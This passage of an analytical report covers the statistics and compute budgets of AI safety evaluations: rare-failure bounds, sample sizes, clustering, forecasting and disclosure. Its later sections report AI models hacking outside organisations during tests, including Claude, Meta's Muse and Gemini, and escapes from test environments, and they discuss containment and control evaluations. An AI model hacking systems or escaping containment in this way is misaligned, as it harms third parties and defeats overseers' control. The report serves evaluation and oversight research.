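The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had an adverse event with a procedure. The rule works well for more than about 30 attempts.

The table shows what a clean result costs at $1.84 per attempt, Kapoor and colleagues' average, and at $100 per attempt, slightly more than AISI paid for a long cyber attempt.

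| Claim about the rate | Attempts without a failure | Cost at $1.84 | Cost at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 | $30,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 | $300,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 | $3 million |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $5.5 million | $300 million |

A model that satisfies the claim can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 attempts without a failure. For an 80% chance, the true rate has to be about 1 in 134,000. A developer that expects an occasional failure can design the test to allow one, but the test then needs about 47,000 attempts to support the same claim.

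The rule also works only if the tester notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events doesn't prove a treatment is harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a grader catches only 80% of dangerous answers, the number of attempts needed rises from 30,000 to 37,500.

Even a low rate of dangerous answers can produce many of them once the public is using a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models process billions of queries a day. If one million of those were requests of the kind tested, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 dangerous answers a day.

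The upper limit is useful for supporting a claim, but it is a poor estimate of the rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, argues that using the limit as a cautious estimate can backfire in later calculations. For example, a developer that adds up limits of 1 in 10,000 for ten kinds of failure gets a total of 1 in 1,000, although the ten rates are very unlikely to all be at their limits.

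The paper favours Bayesian methods, which combine the test results with what the tester already knew, such as how often similar models failed. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of starting assumption. After 30,000 attempts without a failure, two common neutral assumptions give average failure rates of 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 60,000.

### What ten attempts can show

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gives no margin of error, but the standard 95% confidence interval for a sample this small runs from 7% to 65%. A later checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26% to 88%.

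The difference between 3 and 6 could easily be luck. If both checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes instead of six to pass the usual 5% significance test. AISI would need about 42 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. At the price it paid for Claude Opus, the attempts for both checkpoints would cost roughly $7,000 in total.

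Other evidence indicates that the later checkpoint is probably better. Only the later one completed Cooling Tower, and Epoch AI describes it as much stronger than the early version, which was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability.

A difference of one success in 10 attempts means little. For example, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, whereas AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 3 of 10. Both results are compatible with any true success rate between 7% and 55%.

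Ten attempts were nevertheless enough to show that the capability exists, because one genuine success shows that a model can do the task, even if its success rate is uncertain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI did not extend this conclusion to well-defended systems, because its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

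Ten failures would have proved much less. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a tester needs 9 attempts if the success rate is 30%, 29 if it is 10%, and about 300 if it is 1%. It therefore takes far fewer failed attempts to support a claim that a model is unreliable at a task than to support a claim that it can't do it.

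### Why repeating tasks does not replace adding new ones

The Last Ones is one network, so even a thousand attempts at it would leave open how the model would do on another. For an evaluation with many tasks, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all those the tester could have chosen. The uncertainty in the average score then has two sources:

**variance of the average = (variance between tasks + variance within a task ÷ attempts per task) ÷ number of tasks**

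Repeated attempts reduce only the variance within a task, which reflects the model's randomness, and not the variance between tasks, which reflects differences in difficulty.

Suppose a model's chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%. One attempt at each of 96 tasks gives an average score with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Five attempts at each task reduce the margin to 6.8 points, but no number of repeats would bring it below 5.8. Using the same 480 attempts on 480 different tasks would reduce it to 4.5 points.

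Repeats may help even less in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate was 50% on each task in the mixed third, making METR's usual six attempts at each task instead of one would reduce the margin of error by only 15%.

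METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take humans 16 hours or more. METR therefore calls its measurements at that length unstable and doesn't give precise estimates for models with longer time horizons. More attempts at the same five tasks would do little to fix this.

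Adding tasks did reduce the uncertainty. METR (2026) increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.8 hours to 5.3, and the upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the others. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

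AISI has the same problem with its shorter cyber tasks. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. By the zero-event calculation, a model that solves six out of six randomly chosen tasks might still fail up to 39% of similar ones. Counting five attempts at each task as 30 independent successes would wrongly lower that limit to about 10%.

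Even different tasks may not be independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between random samples, and a 95% interval extends about two of them either way. The clustered version is:

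**clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + S ÷ n²)**

To find S, the analyst calculates how far each question's score is from the overall average, multiplies the two differences for every ordered pair of questions in the same group, and adds the products. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, S is positive and the error grows. On DROP, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On a maths test that asks the same questions in several languages, the clustered error was almost twice the ordinary one.

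*evalci* (2026), a paper on software that implements Miller's methods, applies the threefold figure to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller measured it on groups of related questions. For repeated answers, he recommends averaging the attempts at each question and calculating the standard error from those averages.

Clustering can ruin a claim that a behaviour is rare. If a tester reaches 30,000 attempts by trying 300 prompts 100 times each, a rough correction is:

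**equivalent independent attempts = attempts ÷ (1 + (attempts per prompt − 1) × r)**

Here *r* is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same prompt. If *r* is only 0.1, the 30,000 attempts provide as much information as about 2,750 independent ones, and a clean result supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 900 instead of 1 in 10,000. A clean result contains no failures from which to estimate *r*, so the tester has to take *r* from earlier tests or use more prompts with fewer attempts at each.

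### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate per attempt can seem alarming or reassuring depending on how many tries the user gets. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and attempts are independent:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**chance of success in all k attempts = p^k**

| Success rate per attempt | At least once in 10 | Every time in 10 |
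|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Almost 0 |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 0 |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 0 |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |

For misuse, the relevant measure is usually the chance of at least one success, because a criminal who fails can try again. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, so the estimated chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in five tries ranges from 29% to more than 99%. The measure also assumes that failures do the attacker little harm and are easy to recognise. But on a defended network, a failed attack may alert the victim, and someone following instructions for a weapon may not know which of ten answers is right.

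The same formula gives the chance of an accident, but *k* is now the number of times people use the model, which is much larger than the number of attempts in any test. If an agent deletes important files in 1 in 10,000 sessions, the chance of at least one accident in 10,000 sessions is 63%. Jones and colleagues found that the risk over many queries could be high even when no single query was likely to produce harmful instructions. A developer that checks only whether individual prompts reliably cause harm can miss this cumulative risk.

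Reliability, meaning success every time, matters if a company wants to leave an agent unsupervised or use a model to monitor other models. To show a success rate of at least 99%, the model has to complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure. METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99% reliability because it would need many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If errors make 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model will score below 99%.

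As with the customer-service benchmark, one overall success rate hides differences between tasks, so testers should calculate these measures for each task and then average them. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third of METR's two-hour tasks, its average across all of them would be about 50%. Applying the formulas to that average predicts at least one success in six attempts on 98% of tasks, and six successes on 2%. Calculating the measures task by task gives about 66% and 34%. Using the overall rate therefore makes the model look much more dangerous to a defender, and much less reliable to a user, than it is.

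### Making a fixed budget go further

A tester can run far fewer attempts by stopping as soon as the claim is settled. If the tester only wants to know whether a model can do a task at all, the first genuine success is enough. A model with a 30% success rate would need three or four attempts on average instead of ten. But the tester shouldn't then report one success in three attempts as a 33% success rate, because stopping at a success makes the rate look too high.

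Stopping early also works for rare failures. Suppose a developer plans 30,000 attempts at $100 each to show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The first failure will come after about 1,000 attempts on average, when the developer has spent $100,000 of the planned $3 million. If the plan allows no failures, the developer can stop there and fix the problem. It then has to restart the count with new prompts, because the fix may work only on the prompts that exposed the failure.

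Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant difference makes a false alarm more likely. With five checks, a test that normally has a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 14% chance. A tester who wants to look early should decide in advance when to check and use a threshold stricter than 5% at each check.

When comparing two checkpoints, the tester can get more information from the same attempts by giving both the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Some of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. In Miller's example, this reduces the variance by a third. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the 5% level, the number of tasks needed is:

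**tasks = 7.85 × variance of the difference on a task ÷ gap²**

Using typical values, Miller calculates that detecting a gap of 3 percentage points takes about 969 tasks, even if the model's answers have no randomness. On similar assumptions, but with randomness included, five attempts at each of AISI's 96 cyber tasks could detect a gap of about 12 points. Unlimited attempts would reduce the smallest detectable gap only to 9.5 points.

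Scoring partial progress also provides more information from each attempt. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. A pass-or-fail score would discard that information for every unfinished attempt. However, the steps are not equally hard, and a model that gets stuck on one may be able to do later ones it never reaches. On Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment, the early Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT systems, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the equipment.

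A small pilot can show where further attempts would help most. To estimate an average score, the extra attempts should go to tasks with mixed results, since tasks the model always solves need few. For a dangerous capability, it may be better to use them on tasks the model has nearly solved. Testers should calculate the final score for those tasks from new attempts, because reusing the pilot results that guided the choice of tasks can bias the average.

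Miller advises against making the model's answers less random as a substitute for repeating them, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise. In one of his examples, removing the randomness from true-or-false answers triples the smallest variance that testers could otherwise reach. If each answer is a single word, testers can instead read the model's probability for that word, which removes the chance variation without changing the model. This method doesn't work for agents that take many steps.

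### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst cases

Reading probabilities directly also lets researchers study behaviour too rare to appear in a test. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the behaviour. A few prompts usually account for most of the risk, so they use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

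The researchers score each of those ten prompts as −log(−log *p*), where *p* is the prompt's elicitation probability. They then fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a predicted score for, say, the worst prompt in 100,000.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 22,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance. The natural logarithms of 22,000 and 3,000 are about 10 and 8, so the logarithm falls by a fifth when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it falls by another fifth with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a chance of about 1 in 600, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 170.

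Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used Claude models from 2024 and up to 100,000 prompts per substance. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared it with the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time across all settings, and 86% of the time when it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

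Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence, which takes very little computing. A real attacker would accept any correct instructions, so the researchers also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

That version takes far more computing. At 100 answers per prompt, 900 prompts require 90,000 answers, as many as it would take to try 90,000 prompts once each. To save some of this computing, Jones and colleagues suggest that evaluators stop sampling prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten worst, but they didn't test how much this would save.

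In a test of whether forecasts could help a red team choose between a cheap attacker model and a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much, the forecasts picked the right model in 63% of 223 cases. Always choosing the model that succeeded more often would have been right in 54%. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the better choice was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

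The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts people will use later. That assumption fails when attackers study the model and change their approach, or when customers put the model to a new use. The method also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked this only for extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

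A forecast that is often wrong by a factor of ten is more useful as a warning than as support for a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which still requires 30,000 attempts. If results from a few hundred prompts suggest that a failure is likely among the next 100,000, the developer can fix the model before spending the rest of its budget.

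## How training limits reach the evaluation budget

At Kapoor and colleagues' average price, 30,000 attempts cost as much as running 100,000 H100s for 13 minutes. A developer that can afford the cluster can afford the test, but a slow training run can still reduce testing, mostly because of deadlines and priorities.

### How a slow run shrinks the tests

Training and testing often draw on the same pool of chips, so a 100,000-chip run that takes 332 days instead of 183 keeps those chips from other work for five more months. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or received too little to validate their work. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer,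 rejected this account and said long-term research still had most of the compute. The dispute doesn't directly concern safety evaluators, but it suggests that lower-priority work loses out when a shared pool runs short.

If the release date is fixed, each day of delay in training leaves one less day for testing. Suppose a developer plans to release a model 240 days after training starts. If training takes 183 days, 57 days remain for testing. If effective training time is 75% of elapsed time instead of the expected 80%, training takes 12 days longer. That makes the run 7% longer but the testing period 21% shorter. The developer could preserve testing time by postponing the release or stopping training early, and it may do either if it cares enough about the tests.

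Problems in training can also change which version of the model is available to test. If silent data corruption forces a job back to an older checkpoint, any tests on the discarded checkpoints describe a model that the developer won't release. When a run is late, it is also tempting to test a checkpoint from before the end of training and rely on the result. This is risky because the final model may be more capable. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, the later checkpoint completed a range that the earlier one had failed.

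Testers also compete with paying customers for chips. While chips are scarce, running an evaluation may mean giving up revenue worth several times its direct cost.

Extra chips can't shorten a single long attempt, since the model has to take one step after another. Suppose an attempt uses a billion tokens, and the model writes 2% of them at 60 tokens a second and reads the rest. The writing alone takes almost four days. Reading transcripts and repairing faults adds more time, so the shortest possible campaign is:

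**campaign length = set-up time + rounds × (longest attempt + time to read and repair)**

At 15 minutes per transcript, three people need a week to read 480 attempts. If each attempt runs for four days, a round takes about 11 days. A pilot, a main round and a retest after fixes take about 33 days, plus set-up, however many chips the developer has.

### What the lost hours would buy

On 100,000 GPUs, the gap between 44% effective training time with full restarts and 80% with Meta's replica-by-replica recovery is, in GPU-hours a day:

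**100,000 × 24 × (0.80 − 0.44) = 864,000**

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that is about $2.2 million a day, enough to pay for 54 leaderboards like Kapoor and colleagues', which cost $40,000. If ordinary restarts leave 54% of the time for training, as Daly's formula implies, the gain is 624,000 GPU-hours a day, enough to pay for 39 leaderboards.

Testers couldn't use those hours as they occur, because during a restart the chips are idle for only a few minutes at a time and their memory is still needed for the training job. The developer gets the time back at the end of the run, when the cluster becomes free 149 days earlier. This saves about 358 million GPU-hours, worth almost $900 million.

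But it doesn't have to wait that long to pay for tests. The table shows what a generous testing campaign at one checkpoint would cost, based on the figures worked out earlier.

| Part of the campaign | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Five sweeps of AISI's 96 cyber tasks, with an allowance for reruns, on the model and three fine-tuned versions | $24,000 |
| Five attempts at each of 96 week-long tasks, at a billion tokens per attempt | $410,000 |
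| 30,000 attempts to show that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10,000 | $55,000 |
| A set of general agent benchmarks | $40,000 |
| 10,000 automated red-team conversations | $6,000 |
| **Total for model use** | **$535,000** |
| 30 outside specialists for a week | $180,000 |

Running all of this at three checkpoints costs $1.6 million for model use and $540,000 for the specialists. The model use costs as much as about six and a half hours of the 100,000-GPU cluster, or 0.15% of the $1.1 billion cost of the run. The developer would pay less than this, because the estimate is mostly based on list prices. For tests like these, the compute available depends much more on how much managers allocate than on how often the training job fails.

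The comparison does not hold for some other tests. Supporting a claim that a failure happens less than once in a million long attempts would cost $300 million, as much as running the cluster for 50 days. A developer that wants ten fine-tuned versions instead of three needs people to write the training examples and check that each version learned from them. GPU-hours also can't substitute for biologists' work, and nobody has built the 96 week-long tasks in the table.

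### Three views of what limits evaluation

Testing costs grow quickly as tasks get longer, which lends some support to the view that compute is the main limit. AISI's figures of millions of tokens for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one imply that doubling a task's length almost quadruples the tokens, if a working week is 40 hours. At that rate, five attempts at each of 96 four-week tasks would cost about $5.5 million, or 22 hours of the cluster's time. This extrapolation is crude, but testers will need to pay for longer attempts because models keep getting better at long tasks.

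Outside testers also have a much smaller budget than the developer. Kapoor and colleagues faced a spending limit of $5,000 a month, and at that rate the $535,000 campaign would take nearly nine years.

Another view is that testers mostly lack time, staff, good tasks and secure places to run them. Having experts complete 96 week-long tasks once each, for comparison with the model, would take 3,840 hours, or about two years of work for one person. At $150 an hour, this would cost $576,000, more than the model's attempts at the same tasks. The shortage of long tasks already limits what METR can measure. A developer also can't rent spare GPUs from just any cloud provider to test a model whose weights it has to protect. Anthropic now requires restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).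 Testers may therefore be short of secure chips even when the company has plenty of others.

The third view is that evaluation costs too little for training losses to limit it. A company that spends a billion dollars on a run can afford $1.6 million for tests even when the run goes badly. Tests can also run on separate chips, where the training job's failures don't affect them. If a developer tests too little, better restart software won't fix that, because the developer would use the time saved to start another training run.

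These views depend partly on what people mean by safety work. Alignment research that trains many models can use far more compute than a set of tests, so limited compute could constrain the research while hardly affecting the tests.

### OpenAI's compute and its two pauses

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled for compute.

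This is good evidence that a safety team at a rich company can run short of chips. But OpenAI had the chips and used them for something else, so fewer hardware failures would have helped the team only if OpenAI's leaders had given it the freed chip time. The team also did alignment research, so its shortage doesn't show that routine evaluations lacked chips.

Chen reportedly said in September 2026 that 5–10% of OpenAI's compute had moved to safety work. Epoch AI put OpenAI's whole fleet at 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If Chen meant a share of the whole fleet, safety work would have 85,000 to 170,000 H100 equivalents, worth $5 million to $10 million a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Even the lower figure would pay for the $1.6 million campaign three times a day. If he meant only research compute, the amounts would be about half as large.

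Most of that compute is probably used for something other than evaluation. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If it covered a quarter of the company's compute, the overhead would equal 5% of the company's compute. It is unclear whether Chen's figure includes monitoring. On a 100,000-GPU job, a 20% overhead costs $1.2 million a day, so within two days monitoring would cost more than the model use in the whole three-checkpoint campaign.

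OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 provide a better test of whether training takes chips from evaluation. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Constantin reports that during those weeks it strengthened and red-teamed its research systems and continued smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. OpenAI said it paused because developing and testing more capable models inside the company had become riskier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

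In September, however, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Stopping the training should have left more chips for tests, so a chip shortage can't explain why evaluation stopped. The company said it needed the time for safety and security work and that the pause had a "real competitive cost". A lack of safe ways to run the models can explain the pause in evaluation.

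### Anthropic's halt, delay and 14-day hold

Anthropic had a similar problem. In July 2026 it announced that staff reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs had discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If each run was one attempt and cost $10, the average in AISI's cyber tests, the runs cost about $1.4 million in total. Anthropic evidently had enough compute to run many tests, but it then halted external cyber evaluations because it could not be sure of containing the models.

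Other companies also had trouble containing their models. A misconfigured test that Irregular ran gave Meta's Muse model internet access, and the model hacked another company. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability. More chips would have let these companies run more tests but would not have fixed the faulty test environments.

As part of the repairs, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April, Fortune (2026) reports, and it cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. The traffic restriction makes an escape less likely, but tests that need the open internet now require special arrangements, which may slow them down.

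At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later than planned. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei's main reasons, which were to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI companies should slow down enough to develop the technology safely, but opposes a complete stop.

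If Anthropic had reserved 100,000 H100s for the run, a six-week delay would free about 100 million GPU-hours. This figure is only an illustration because the size of the planned cluster isn't public, and Anthropic may not have used the freed chips for testing. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had also transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to safety and security work, and was transferring more than 100 others. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

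Here safety work delayed training, rather than a slow training run limiting the tests. This fits the view that people and time are scarce. Two months earlier, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

But the evidence comes from Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts. It adds that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in October, before its stock market listing. The blogger believes that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but doubts that the delay did it much harm.

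Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of an advanced model to run more tests and improve monitoring, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. This is the clearest case of a developer giving evaluation more time. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called such delays costly.

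Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day hold after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the hold, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can still use the model if Anthropic considers it safe for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a hold of 60 to 90 days.

Fourteen days is enough for one 11-day round of long tests if the tasks and sandboxes are ready beforehand, but it leaves no time to fix a serious problem and repeat the round. A 60-day hold would allow five rounds, and a 90-day hold eight. But the hold restricts only one use of the model, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Customers could in principle get the model before the 14 days end, so a separate rule would have to guarantee that testing finishes before release.

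### Reserving chips and using spares

A developer can protect its tests from a late run by reserving chips for them before training starts:

**GPUs to reserve = GPU-hours for one round ÷ hours in which the round must finish**

At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the $535,000 evaluation campaign uses up to 214,000 GPU-hours. Finishing it in four days would take about 2,200 GPUs, or 2% of the 100,000-GPU cluster. Reserving those GPUs for the whole 183-day run would lengthen training by about four days. The developer could release them for other work between testing rounds, as long as the testers can reclaim them on a fixed date.

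Some of the tests could run on the training cluster's spare machines. In Quirk and colleagues' cluster, 8.6% of racks are in reserve and 4.6% are under repair. The difference, 4% or about 2,900 GPUs, is idle and is more than the campaign needs. If the spares were fast enough, they could run the whole round without slowing training.

Each of the cluster's four zones had 22 spare racks and on average about 12 under repair, but the number under repair varied by chance, and in a bad week a zone could run out of spares. The training job therefore has to be able to take its spares back within minutes, which ends any evaluation attempts running on them. A ten-minute attempt loses little, but a four-day attempt could lose days of work unless the scaffold regularly saves both the agent's memory and the state of its sandbox. Spares therefore suit question-and-answer tests and short tasks, and long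 tasks are better run on reserved chips.

Spare machines that have just come back from repair may still be faulty, and a chip that returns wrong answers can lower the model's score without anyone noticing. Spares also share a network with the training run. After the escapes of 2026, it would be reckless to let a model practise hacking from that network, so the sandboxes should run on a separate one, even if spare GPUs generate the model's answers.

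Restarts are too short for testing, but if training stops for days, perhaps while engineers trace silent corruption, testers can run tests on the idle machines. They need to have the tests ready, because they won't know when the pause will come.

### When to test and for how long

Some developers have used growth in training compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms, had grown fourfold since the last one, or after six months of improvements from methods such as fine-tuning. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since rewritten these documents.

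Suppose the last model a developer assessed used as much training compute as Llama 3, and the developer is now training the model that uses 5 × 10^26 operations. Leaving aside algorithmic progress, the run reaches the fourfold threshold when it is 30% complete, which is day 56 at 80% effective training time and day 101 at 44%. The run would end before the next threshold, so a developer following this rule alone would run no tests during the last 70% of training. Under a rule based on dates, the developer would test at regular intervals, but might test almost the same model twice in a month when training progressed slowly. Testing at whichever trigger comes first avoids the worst of both problems.

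Tests during training can be short automated sweeps. These are enough to show whether an ability is growing quickly, and they let engineers find faults in the sandbox before the results matter. The developer should run the full test campaign at the end of training and again after any later training that changes the model. It should then freeze the version it intends to release. If the developer keeps improving the model while outsiders are testing it, it should repeat at least the tests that came closest to showing a dangerous ability.

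A model may start writing code on the company's own servers weeks before release, so tests of hacking and of whether it evades control need to come before internal use begins, rather than at the end of this schedule. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments before a company starts training a new frontier model, before it starts using one internally, and before release.

Outside testers need calendar time more than anything else. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days for work that had previously taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. The people it interviewed blamed the shorter testing periods on competition and the rush to release new models. When a round of long tasks takes 11 days, a tester who gets one week can't finish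 it.

Testers who work inside a company can start earlier. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has committed to doing the same. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's plans, reports that the companies are not giving these evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators who can see the schedule for upcoming checkpoints can prepare for them, but those who see only the finished model have little advantage over other outside testers.

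### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice sets rules for both the timing of evaluations and the resources for them. Signatories must carry out a full risk-management process around a release and also define trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life. They can base these points on measures such as time, training compute or stage of development. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations. A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the code with light tests at the fourfold threshold and a full evaluation before release.

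For full evaluations, the code calls for developers to give their teams enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, along with enough staff and engineering support. This covers most of the difficulties described above. The code doesn't specify how many GPU-hours or attempts are enough, which is understandable because the right number depends on the claim. A developer that planned 30,000 attempts but managed only 3,000 because its training run was late could still describe its resources as adequate. A regulator would have to ask what the developer had planned and whether it weakened the claim in its final report to reflect the smaller number of attempts.

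The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. High demand for evaluators could make the second exception more common. Developers can reduce that problem by booking evaluators when they book the chips, months before they know exactly when training will end.

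### The figures an outsider needs

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of deciding case by case when to slow down. Evaluation resources also need to be predictable and verifiable. Even a figure that sounds large, such as "5–10% of compute" or "141,000 runs", doesn't show what the company tested, how hard it tried or what it skipped. An outsider could judge an evaluation campaign from the figures below. Embedded evaluators or auditors could check many of them against the scheduler's logs, so the company could keep sensitive details private.

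| Figure to disclose | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Total GPU-hours for the training run, its planned and actual end dates, and its effective training time, with the definition used | Whether the run was late and how much of the delay came from failures |
| GPU-hours for evaluation, listed separately from monitoring and alignment research | Whether a large safety budget included much testing |
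| Compute, staff and days planned for testing before the run, and the amounts actually used | Whether testing shrank when training ran late |
| The checkpoint used for each test, and all training done afterwards | Whether the results apply to the released model |
| Tasks, attempts per task and token limit for each evaluation | How strong a claim the results can support |
| Attempts lost to infrastructure errors, tasks left out, and the number of reruns | Whether faults made the model look less capable |
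| Fine-tuned versions tested, the method and amount of training for each, and whether safeguards were on | How hard testers tried to find hidden abilities |
| Hours worked by experts, and the number of transcripts that people read | Whether anyone checked the automated results |
| Each outside tester's start and end dates, spending limit and type of access | Whether outsiders had time to finish a round and repeat it |
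| Dates of first internal use, test results, the release decision and release | Whether the results came early enough to affect the decision |
| Tests that the developer cancelled, shortened or halted, with the reason for each | Whether chips, people, time or containment was the limit |
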